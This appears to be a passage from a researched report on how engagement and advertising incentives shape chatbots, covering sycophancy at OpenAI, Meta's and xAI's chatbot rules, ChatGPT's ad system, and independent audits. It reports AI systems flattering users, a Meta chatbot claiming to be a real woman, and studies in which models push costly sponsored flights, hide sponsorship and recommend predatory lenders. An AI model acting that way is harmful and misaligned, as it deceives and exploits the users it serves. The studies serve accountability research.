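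The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to approve or disapprove of their behaviour. Those who received approval rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. In a separate experiment, telling people the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

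The 13% figure probably overstates the commercial benefit of flattery. The comparison chatbot treated people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so few people would be eager to use it again. A kind but honest chatbot might have kept more of them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, partly because participants often took neutral answers as approval. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, whereas OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people came back.

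Many participants called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair", so they apparently did not notice the flattery. That may be why OpenAI's test users were content with a model that others mocked once examples spread online. If users object only to flattery they notice, a company has a reason to make it less obvious but little reason to remove it.

### Usage targets after the rollback

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered and validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

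OpenAI had strong reasons to act. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Neither the cases nor the estimates show how many people would have become ill without ChatGPT.

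Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to internal messages. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals including a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. The company gave customers a choice of personalities and planned to let adults have erotic conversations.

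OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether people return, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but in a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use it more, but the company can't tell from a count of daily users whether people return because they are lonely or because ChatGPT helps them.

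The reporters do not describe any safeguard that OpenAI removed to reach the 5% target, which weakens the target as evidence. The company had already accepted some dissatisfaction when it launched GPT-5, and another update in October improved how the model responded to people in distress. But the memo shows that managers had a numerical goal for usage soon after a safety improvement had made the product less popular. It's not clear whether they had an equally precise goal for limiting harm.

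### Meta's rules for its chatbots

A company also shapes a chatbot by writing rules for the people who train it. Meta set out its rules in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that Reuters described in August 2025. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. The standards allowed chatbots to role-play romance with minors, within certain limits. They also allowed chatbots to give false medical information, because no Meta policy required them to be accurate.

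The document placed no restriction on chatbots claiming to be human or suggesting a meeting in person. In March 2025 a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems set off to visit a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and given him an address. He fell on the way and later died. Meta declined to comment on his death. A rule against claiming to be human would be easy to write but would make a companion chatbot less convincing.

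Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on minors were mistaken and contradicted company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. A simple drafting error is harder to believe because so many departments approved the document.

Two people familiar with the meetings told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers in 2024 for launching digital companions too cautiously, and that he was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment.

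Documents from a New Mexico lawsuit later supported part of the story. They show that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* describes an internal summary from February 2024 in which a colleague wrote that Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams had proposed, but still wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Messages from the following month suggest that he opposed parental controls.

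Zuckerberg wrote none of these messages, and Stone denied the state's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. In August 2026, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court included sexualised conversations with Meta's chatbots in its findings on harmful engagement (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*).

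According to the February summary, Zuckerberg's reason was "choice and non-censorship", a principle rather than a revenue target. Some OpenAI employees had similarly argued in 2020 that adults should be free to use AI companions as they liked. But the principle is harder to apply to minors, and Zuckerberg's reported complaint about boring chatbots is about the product's appeal.

Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, thinks the motive is commercial. She told Reuters that the best way to sustain usage is to exploit people's desire "to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed". But she left Meta in 2023, so she did not witness the 2024 decisions.

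### Grok and the race for attention

The chatbot Grok belongs to xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which also owned X by 2025. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that Musk spent much of 2025 trying to make Grok more popular. In meetings he promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to the chatbot.

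xAI loosened its limits over the same months. It had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when they labelled data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that advice had changed, and one person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. xAI also released animated companions with instructions to hold users' attention through emotion. One companion had instructions to act possessive and extremely jealous, and another to offer a fun question or a story whenever the conversation stalled.

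For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. X's safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In December xAI built its image editor into X, where anyone with an account could use it.

Users were soon asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to January 8, 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. An analysis by The New York Times (2026) found that Grok's images outnumbered the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that the company fixed any failures immediately.

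xAI first limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), though the separate Grok app still offered it free. Critics complained that the company was now charging for the abuse. Less than a week later, xAI announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. The Washington Post found that users in the United States could still make such images in the app after X announced restrictions.

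Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher between January 1 and 19 than over the same dates in December. The scandal gave Grok a lot of publicity, but Musk was also promoting a new model, so it is unclear from this figure how many people came for the images. The evidence that xAI sacrificed safety for growth comes mostly from unnamed former employees, although the reporters obtained the companions' instructions themselves. Musk has long presented Grok as a less restricted alternative to other chatbots, so he may have wanted looser rules even without a usage target.

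### The same pressure without advertising

ChatGPT carried no ads in 2025, but OpenAI still trained it on users' approval, launched the version people returned to, and set a target for daily users. A company can therefore make these decisions without advertising revenue. OpenAI needed subscribers and investors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, it had to deliver extraordinary revenue growth to support a valuation of about $500 billion.

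Subscriptions and ads reward somewhat different behaviour. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent to answer. The company keeps $17 if the subscriber sends 300 messages, but only $5 if they send 1,500. If the same chatbot were free and earned two cents a message from ads, the company would make $3 after costs from the person who sends 300 messages and $15 from the one who sends 1,500. A company that sells subscriptions wants people to return often enough to keep paying, but long conversations cost it money, whereas a company that sells ads benefits from both frequent visits and long conversations.

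OpenAI's emphasis on whether users return each day or week fits a subscription business. Musk's interest in how many seconds people spend using a chatbot fits advertising better, but time spent can also impress investors. David Evan Harris, who once worked on responsible AI at Meta, told the Washington Post that AI companies were trying to show "that their user bases are really growing" and that people might pay for their products.

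OpenAI started selling ads in 2026, so critics of advertising could argue that it had been building an audience for advertisers. But neither its own account of the GPT-4o update nor the reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries gives future advertising as a reason for the launch. To show that ads add to the pressure, critics would need evidence that a company changed a chatbot's training or launch tests after it began earning money from each conversation.

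## Advertising inside chatbot conversations

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, so there are now ten months of evidence about how a company runs a chatbot that earns money from ads. Most of it comes from OpenAI. Independent researchers have studied how far a chatbot can steer people towards a sponsor, but mostly with designs that OpenAI says it doesn't use.

### From "last resort" to 89 countries

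In May 2024 Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard that he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and thought of ads as a "last resort". Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) quote both phrases in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* and explain that AI companies have turned to ads anyway because chatbots are expensive to run and usage has grown faster than revenue.

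In December 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's work on ads because Google's Gemini was catching up and he wanted staff to improve ChatGPT first. Weeks later, on January 16, 2026, OpenAI published its advertising plans in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription, would see ads. More expensive plans would stay ad-free.

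Within six weeks of the February launch, the business was earning at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to reports cited by Maier, Sopa and colleagues in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). By the end of August the rate was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and ads were running in more than 40 countries. In October the company announced that it was expanding to 89 countries and that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the total as 83, but its figures of 63 countries in September and 26 new ones add up to 89.

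OpenAI still had more ad space than it could sell. In early November it signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, whose software lets advertisers buy space on many websites, to fill unused slots in ChatGPT (The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*). By early December, the annual rate had reached $3 billion.

Spread across 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about $2.50 per user a year. Meta's ads bring in up to $84 a year per daily user of its apps. The comparison is rough, because daily users are more valuable than weekly ones and ChatGPT's heaviest users often pay to avoid ads. But the gap suggests how much more OpenAI might earn by showing more ads or making them more effective.

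### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises the steps. Suppose someone asks for help planning a weekend in Santa Fe.

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It looks for ads whose own numbers are close, such as ads for hotels and car hire.
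2. A language model trained for this job reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters remove ads that break OpenAI's policies, miss the advertiser's chosen audience, exceed its budget or repeat another ad. The system also scores how relevant each ad is and how likely people are to engage with it.
4. An auction decides which ad wins and what it costs.
5. A last check can block an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late.
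6. ChatGPT shows the winner below its answer, with a neutral introduction written by a separate model.

On its help page for advertisers, OpenAI calls its auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", like the search auction described earlier. Advertisers can pay for each showing or each click, and can ask the system to look for people likely to buy. When they pay by the showing, OpenAI can earn money from a long chat about anything, but when they pay by the click, it gains more from chats in which someone is about to buy something. By August, most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or results, which weakens OpenAI's incentive to prolong conversations but strengthens its incentive to make them commercial.

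ChatGPT's ad system uses different models and code from the system that writes answers, so ChatGPT can reply even if the ad system fails. According to an unofficial summary of an interview with OpenAI's Asad Awan, the model that writes the answer has no information about which ad appears beside it. If so, a hotel that advertises beside an answer about Santa Fe can't buy a more favorable description in that answer.

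However, separate code doesn't prevent managers from changing the answering model to increase ad revenue. For example, they could A/B test two versions of ChatGPT, one of which tends to end its answers by suggesting things to buy. That version would probably produce more clicks on the ads below. If the test results included ad revenue, managers could choose the version that earned more without giving any advertiser access to the model. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI does this.

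### Five principles and how to check them

OpenAI's January announcement set out five principles. Outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Principle | What OpenAI promises | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Mission alignment | Advertising supports its mission and wider access to AI | Very little, since this concerns motives |
| Answer independence | Ads don't influence answers, and are separate and labelled | Labels and placement easily; influence only through large tests |
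| Conversation privacy | Advertisers don't see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data | What advertisers receive, but not how OpenAI uses the data itself |
| Choice and control | Users can turn off personalisation and delete ad data, and there will always be a paid plan without ads | The settings and plans, but not whether deletion is complete |
| Long-term value | OpenAI doesn't optimise for time spent, and puts trust and user experience above revenue | Almost nothing without internal documents |

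Researchers could test answer independence by asking the same questions many times before and after a company starts advertising, and counting how often ChatGPT recommends the company's products. If the rate rose from 20% to 30%, about 300 answers from each period would usually be enough to detect the change. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 from each period. Brin and Page worried about this kind of small bias in 1998. OpenAI might also update the model between the two periods, so the researchers would have to track similar companies that did not advertise.

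The privacy principle covers the data OpenAI shares but puts few limits on the data it collects. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of a conversation, to past chats and to a user's earlier responses to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. But if a firm's ad appears only in conversations about divorce, the firm can guess that visitors who clicked on it were discussing divorce. OpenAI says it has guardrails against such narrow targeting. Advertisers can also add a tool called a pixel to their websites that sends OpenAI data on what people did after clicking.

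Free users can opt out of all ads, but they then get fewer messages a day. The promise of a paid plan without ads doesn't cover every paid plan. The paid Go plan already has ads, and OpenAI has not ruled out adding them to others, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

The promise about time spent also covers less than it may seem to. In October 2025, ChatGPT's managers set a 5% target for daily active users, which a company can pursue without trying to lengthen anyone's visit.

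OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, but it did not publish the figures. Trust is also a poor measure of hidden influence, because people who don't notice a chatbot steering them have no reason to trust it less.

### What Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic do

Maier and colleagues note that Google brought ads to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and in eleven more countries by that December. But Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google had no plans to put ads in its Gemini chatbot. Google earns billions of dollars from search ads each month, so it can wait to advertise in Gemini.

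Meta uses people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. It announced the policy in October 2025, effective December 16. Meta excluded sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. It gave users no way to opt out, but initially left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A Meta AI chat can therefore earn advertising money without containing an ad, and chats that reveal more about a user are more useful for targeting.

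Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that xAI would let them pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. He thought the ideal time to advertise a product was when a user asked how to solve the problem it addressed. Taken literally, this plan would remove the separation between ads and answers that OpenAI promises, but it may change before launch.

Anthropic, which relies on revenue from subscriptions and business customers, promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads and paid product placement. It argued that people tell chatbots personal things and should not have to wonder whether the advice serves an advertiser. It also ran television commercials that showed chatbots interrupting personal advice with sales pitches. Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had promised not to run ads that way. Anthropic did not rule out changing its policy, but said it would explain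 its reasons if it did.

### When a company tells its model to favour sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, respond when the company running them asks them to promote sponsors. In most of the tests, the model worked as an assistant on a flight-booking site, and its standing instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline can't explain the results.

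Researchers devised seven situations in which the user's interest conflicts with the company's. The figures for framing, disclosure and price cover only conversations in which the model mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Situation | Choice that favours the company | How often models made it |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar flights, with the sponsored one costing about twice as much | Recommend the sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37%, Claude Opus 4.5 28% |
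| The user asks to book an airline that isn't a sponsor | Bring up the sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 88% |
| The model describes both flights | Praise the sponsored one more | Grok 4.1 Fast 95%, Qwen 3 Next 66%, Claude Opus 4.5 almost never |
| The user may care that a flight is sponsored | Leave out the sponsorship | Average 65%, GPT-5.1 89%, Claude Opus 4.5 98% |
| The sponsored flight has a drawback, its price | Leave out the price | Average 21%, most leading models near zero |
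| The user asks for help with a maths problem the model can solve | Also recommend a paid study service | Gemini 3 Pro 31%, GPT models did not |
| The user needs money and the sponsor is a predatory lender | Recommend the lender | GPT-5.1 71% |

In the first test, 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Good behaviour in one test did not predict good behaviour in another. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight but hardly ever disclosed that a flight it mentioned was sponsored. The researchers found no false statements about the flights' prices, durations or stops, so checking those details would not have exposed the bias.

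The models also responded to hints about the user's wealth, such as an occupation. On average, they recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed wealthy and 49% of those who seemed poor. Claude Opus 4.5 showed almost no gap, while DeepSeek-R1 showed one of 62 percentage points. The average gap widened when models reasoned before answering, mainly because they then recommended the sponsored flight to wealthy users more often.

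Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off with a formula:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ user's wealth + γ × commission

Here α is the model's general readiness to recommend the sponsor, β the weight it gives to the user's finances, and γ the weight it gives to the company's commission. An extra $700 is 35% of the wealth of someone with $2,000 but 0.35% for someone with $200,000, so a model with a high β will recommend the sponsor to the first user far less often. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the size of the commission. This suggests that they were following a request to favour sponsors, sometimes making exceptions when the harm was obvious, without working out how to earn the company the most.

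That is still a poor defence of the recommendation to wealthy users, who can more easily afford the extra cost but get nothing for it.

An instruction to serve only the customer lowered the rate with many models, though often not to zero. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, it usually raised the rate, often to above 90%. A company can't assume that such an instruction will protect its users, and would have to test each model separately.

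Wu and colleagues were partly measuring obedience. Companies train models to follow the instructions of whoever deploys them, and a human travel agent given the same instructions might also push the sponsored flight. Under the design OpenAI describes, the model that writes ChatGPT's answers receives no such instructions. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

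### Asking for a table first

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models from the original study. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight in 46.9% of trials on average, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B.

They then added a short request to the user's message, asking the assistant to start with a neutral comparison table. The average fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. The more expensive flight is hard to justify when both prices appear side by side. A user who suspects the bias can therefore remove it easily, but users who trust the assistant have no reason to ask for a table.

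The exception was the harmful product, payday loans. When a user described being in financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, the OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Comparing loans doesn't help someone who shouldn't take one. Maier and colleagues conclude that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve this problem, which leaves safety training as the remaining solution.

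These last figures may be somewhat too high because the researchers counted any reply that named a lender or a payday loan, even if it warned against borrowing. They checked 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the rate by less than 2%, but that sample is too small to rule out an error several times larger.

The replication also showed how easily software errors can distort these measurements. An early version of the team's software gave the judging model too little room to finish its reasoning, which produced a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7%. Another mistake made models appear to hide sponsorship in only 3% of cases. The team found both errors because the results disagreed with the original study. A company testing its own chatbot would have no earlier study to alert it to such errors, and it might welcome the low numbers.

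### How much a chatbot can sway buyers

Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a real catalogue and picked a book to receive. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot built on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

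| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

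The last column averages how accurately people named the promoted books, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

The difference between using search and using a chatbot was small enough to be chance (22.4% versus 26.8%). Telling the chatbot to persuade users had a much larger effect, which was similar for all five models.

Labels and a warning lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, since the margins of error include a fall of about 12 points as well as no fall at all. Even a fall of 12 points would leave the labelled chatbot far more persuasive than the search page.

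Whether the persuasion hurt anyone is less clear. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, only about 5% more participants in the persuasion groups gave theirs up. However, sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the others. In a real market, the sellers who can pay most for promotion may be those with the highest profit margins, and buyers could lose more.

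Neither Salvi's persuasive chatbot nor Wu's biased assistant works the way OpenAI says ChatGPT does. The neutral chatbot, where placement alone had little effect, is more like ChatGPT but still not a close match. It put sponsored books at the top of its recommendations, while ChatGPT puts labelled ads below an answer written without them.

The results suggest why companies may be tempted to let their chatbots persuade users to buy sponsored products. People chose sponsored books 2.3 times as often with the persuasive chatbot as with the neutral one. If advertisers paid for each sale, a company that let its chatbot persuade could more than double its income from the same conversations, and most users would not notice.

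### Have the first rules held?

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the day the ads began and published an essay in The New York Times two days later. She did not think ads were wrong in themselves, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. But she worried that later ones would not, because advertising would give the company strong reasons to override its rules. She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which had once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies. She also suggested other sources of funding and forms of outside oversight that might prevent OpenAI from abandoning its principles.

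Several of the original limits have loosened since then.

| January or February 2026 | Later change |
|---|---|
| Ads only for people logged in to an account | By May, US advertisers could also reach people who weren't logged in |
| A small group of advertisers working directly with OpenAI | Self-service buying from May, and over 100,000 advertisers by October |
| Ads at the bottom of answers | From October, tests of picture ads while ChatGPT generates an image |
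| Ads that lead to a business's product | From September, tests of "Sponsored Agents", which chat with users on a business's behalf |

None of these changes clearly breaks one of the five principles, and OpenAI had said from the start that it would add formats and expand. But some of them make a safeguard harder to apply. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported the change for people who aren't logged in. OpenAI had promised not to show ads on accounts that it predicts belong to someone under 18, but it has much less information for predicting the age of a visitor without an account. OpenAI also said in February that it would be careful about which advertisers it admitted. That is easier with a few dozen large brands than with 100,000 businesses, most of which joined after late August. Meta's experience suggests that fraud is a serious risk on a self-service platform that sells ads to almost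 anyone. No public figures show how much fraud OpenAI has found.

Schoon (2026) points out in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that the ads shown while ChatGPT generates an image use time that people would otherwise spend waiting. OpenAI labels the ads and keeps them separate from the image. But a company that can sell waiting time has slightly less reason to shorten it.

Sponsored Agents come closest to what Salvi and colleagues tested. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes them as agents that people can talk to after clicking an ad. Users choose to talk to a business and presumably expect a sales pitch, so the agents don't break the promise about ChatGPT's own answers. But in the experiment, participants who had been warned and could see the labels still chose sponsored books more than half the time. OpenAI had said in January that users might soon be able to question an ad directly,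 so the agents are poor evidence that it abandoned its original plan.

The rule on sensitive subjects is the most important one to watch. In February, OpenAI barred ads near subjects such as health, mental health and politics during the test. In October, it said it keeps ads out of "emotionally vulnerable, sensitive, or otherwise unsuitable contexts", according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The same announcement included results for WeightWatchers and Dose, a wellness brand. Their ads may have appeared only beside recipes and shopping questions. But companies like these would gain most from advertising to people who ask about their weight or health, which gives OpenAI a reason to define "sensitive" narrowly. Outsiders could test how OpenAI applies the rule by asking ChatGPT many health questions and recording which ads appear.

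OpenAI also plans to have two outside firms, DoubleVerify and IAS, check where ads appear. These are brand-safety checks, so they don't test whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers.

So far, the first half of Hitzig's prediction has come true, and the second half remains unproven. OpenAI still states the same principles, and no public evidence shows that an advertiser has influenced an answer. But her prediction had no deadline, and only ten months have passed, whereas Facebook took about seven years to retreat from its early privacy promises. Ads still bring in only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, so the company would not yet gain much by breaking its principles.

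## Independent audits and who pays the auditor

Outsiders cannot check most of OpenAI's promises about advertising or how many scam ads Meta runs. Many critics therefore want independent audits, in which a party the company does not control examines its systems or claims. But companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives them some influence over even an honest one. Researchers have tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor, though in factories rather than AI companies.

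### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory hired its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories.

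Factory owners, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers beforehand that the existing reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but measuring a textile plant's pollution properly cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers put about half the plants, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

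1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
2. A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

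Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors also put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the repeat measurements fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest firms.

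The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released cleaner waste water. A few extreme readings account for part of this drop, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

Only the worst polluters cleaned up, probably because of how the regulator set penalties. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little if its auditor reported its pollution accurately.

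Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also warn that the benefits might fade after two years if the people repeating the measurements started to collude with the auditors.

### When inspectors compete for customers

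Random assignment stops a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Vehicle inspections show what can happen when customers choose their own inspector. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. The garages could not compete on the price of a test, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should have failed.

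Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase amounts to passing roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate. New garages, which badly needed customers, responded more strongly to competition than established ones.

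The effect in New York was small, perhaps because most garages there already had competitors. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where about half of the local markets had only one inspection company. When a new competitor arrived, the existing companies' pass rate for older vehicles rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and local air pollution rose by about 20%. The change was largest where a monopoly ended. Barahona and colleagues recommend having companies compete for the sole right to inspect cars in an area, or assigning each driver to a station.

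The two kinds of study fit a simple condition. An auditor who cares only about money will report a bad result if

chance that a check exposes a false report × cost of exposure > chance that an honest report loses the client × future profit from that client

Suppose an audit firm expects $5 million in profit from a client over the next five years, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. An honest but harsh report then costs the firm $1.5 million on average. If being caught lying would cost it $10 million in fines and lost business, lying is more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 15%. When someone other than the client assigns the auditor, a harsh report no longer puts future profit at risk, so even a small chance of exposure is enough to make honesty more profitable. Some chance of exposure is still necessary, because an auditor with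 guaranteed pay could do no work.

### Who audits the large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. It also has to verify the auditor's capabilities and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. The law sets some limits, such as banning fees that depend on the result and barring the same firm from auditing a platform for more than ten years in a row. But a platform may drop an auditor after one critical report.

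The auditor gives a separate opinion on the platform's compliance with each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The duties range from narrow ones, such as confirming receipt of a complaint, to very broad ones, above all the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that if the report is not positive, the platform must act on the auditor's recommendations or give its reasons for refusing. The platform must also publish the report, though it may remove sensitive information.

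Van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), who work for the accounting firm KPMG, write that 18 of 19 platforms received negative reports overall in the first year. The exception was Wikipedia, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). A platform gets a negative report if it fails a single duty, so these results may be less severe than they sound. A platform with 30 duties and an independent 11% chance of failing each would have only a 3% chance of passing them all.

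The opinions on individual duties were much milder. KPMG (2026) found that negative opinions fell from 11% in the first year to 6% in the second, while positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%. Platforms may have improved, but KPMG audits some of them and has an interest in showing that the system works. The percentages also exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion, so the results look better when a duty moves from "negative" to "no opinion".

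### What the auditors did not examine

Auditors working under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) often gave no opinion on the duties that mattered most. When the European Commission was already investigating a platform's compliance with a duty, most of the large accounting firms declined to assess that duty, saying the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions, including those on systemic risk, on which Ernst & Young reached no conclusion about Facebook. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this and says an investigation is a reason for auditors to look harder.

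The first audit's opinion on systemic risk could not have alerted the Commission to Meta's scam ads, because EY did not give one. The European Commission had written in its rules for the audits that they help to assess compliance "early on". By the end of 2025, it had not formally said whether auditors may withhold their opinions in this way, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

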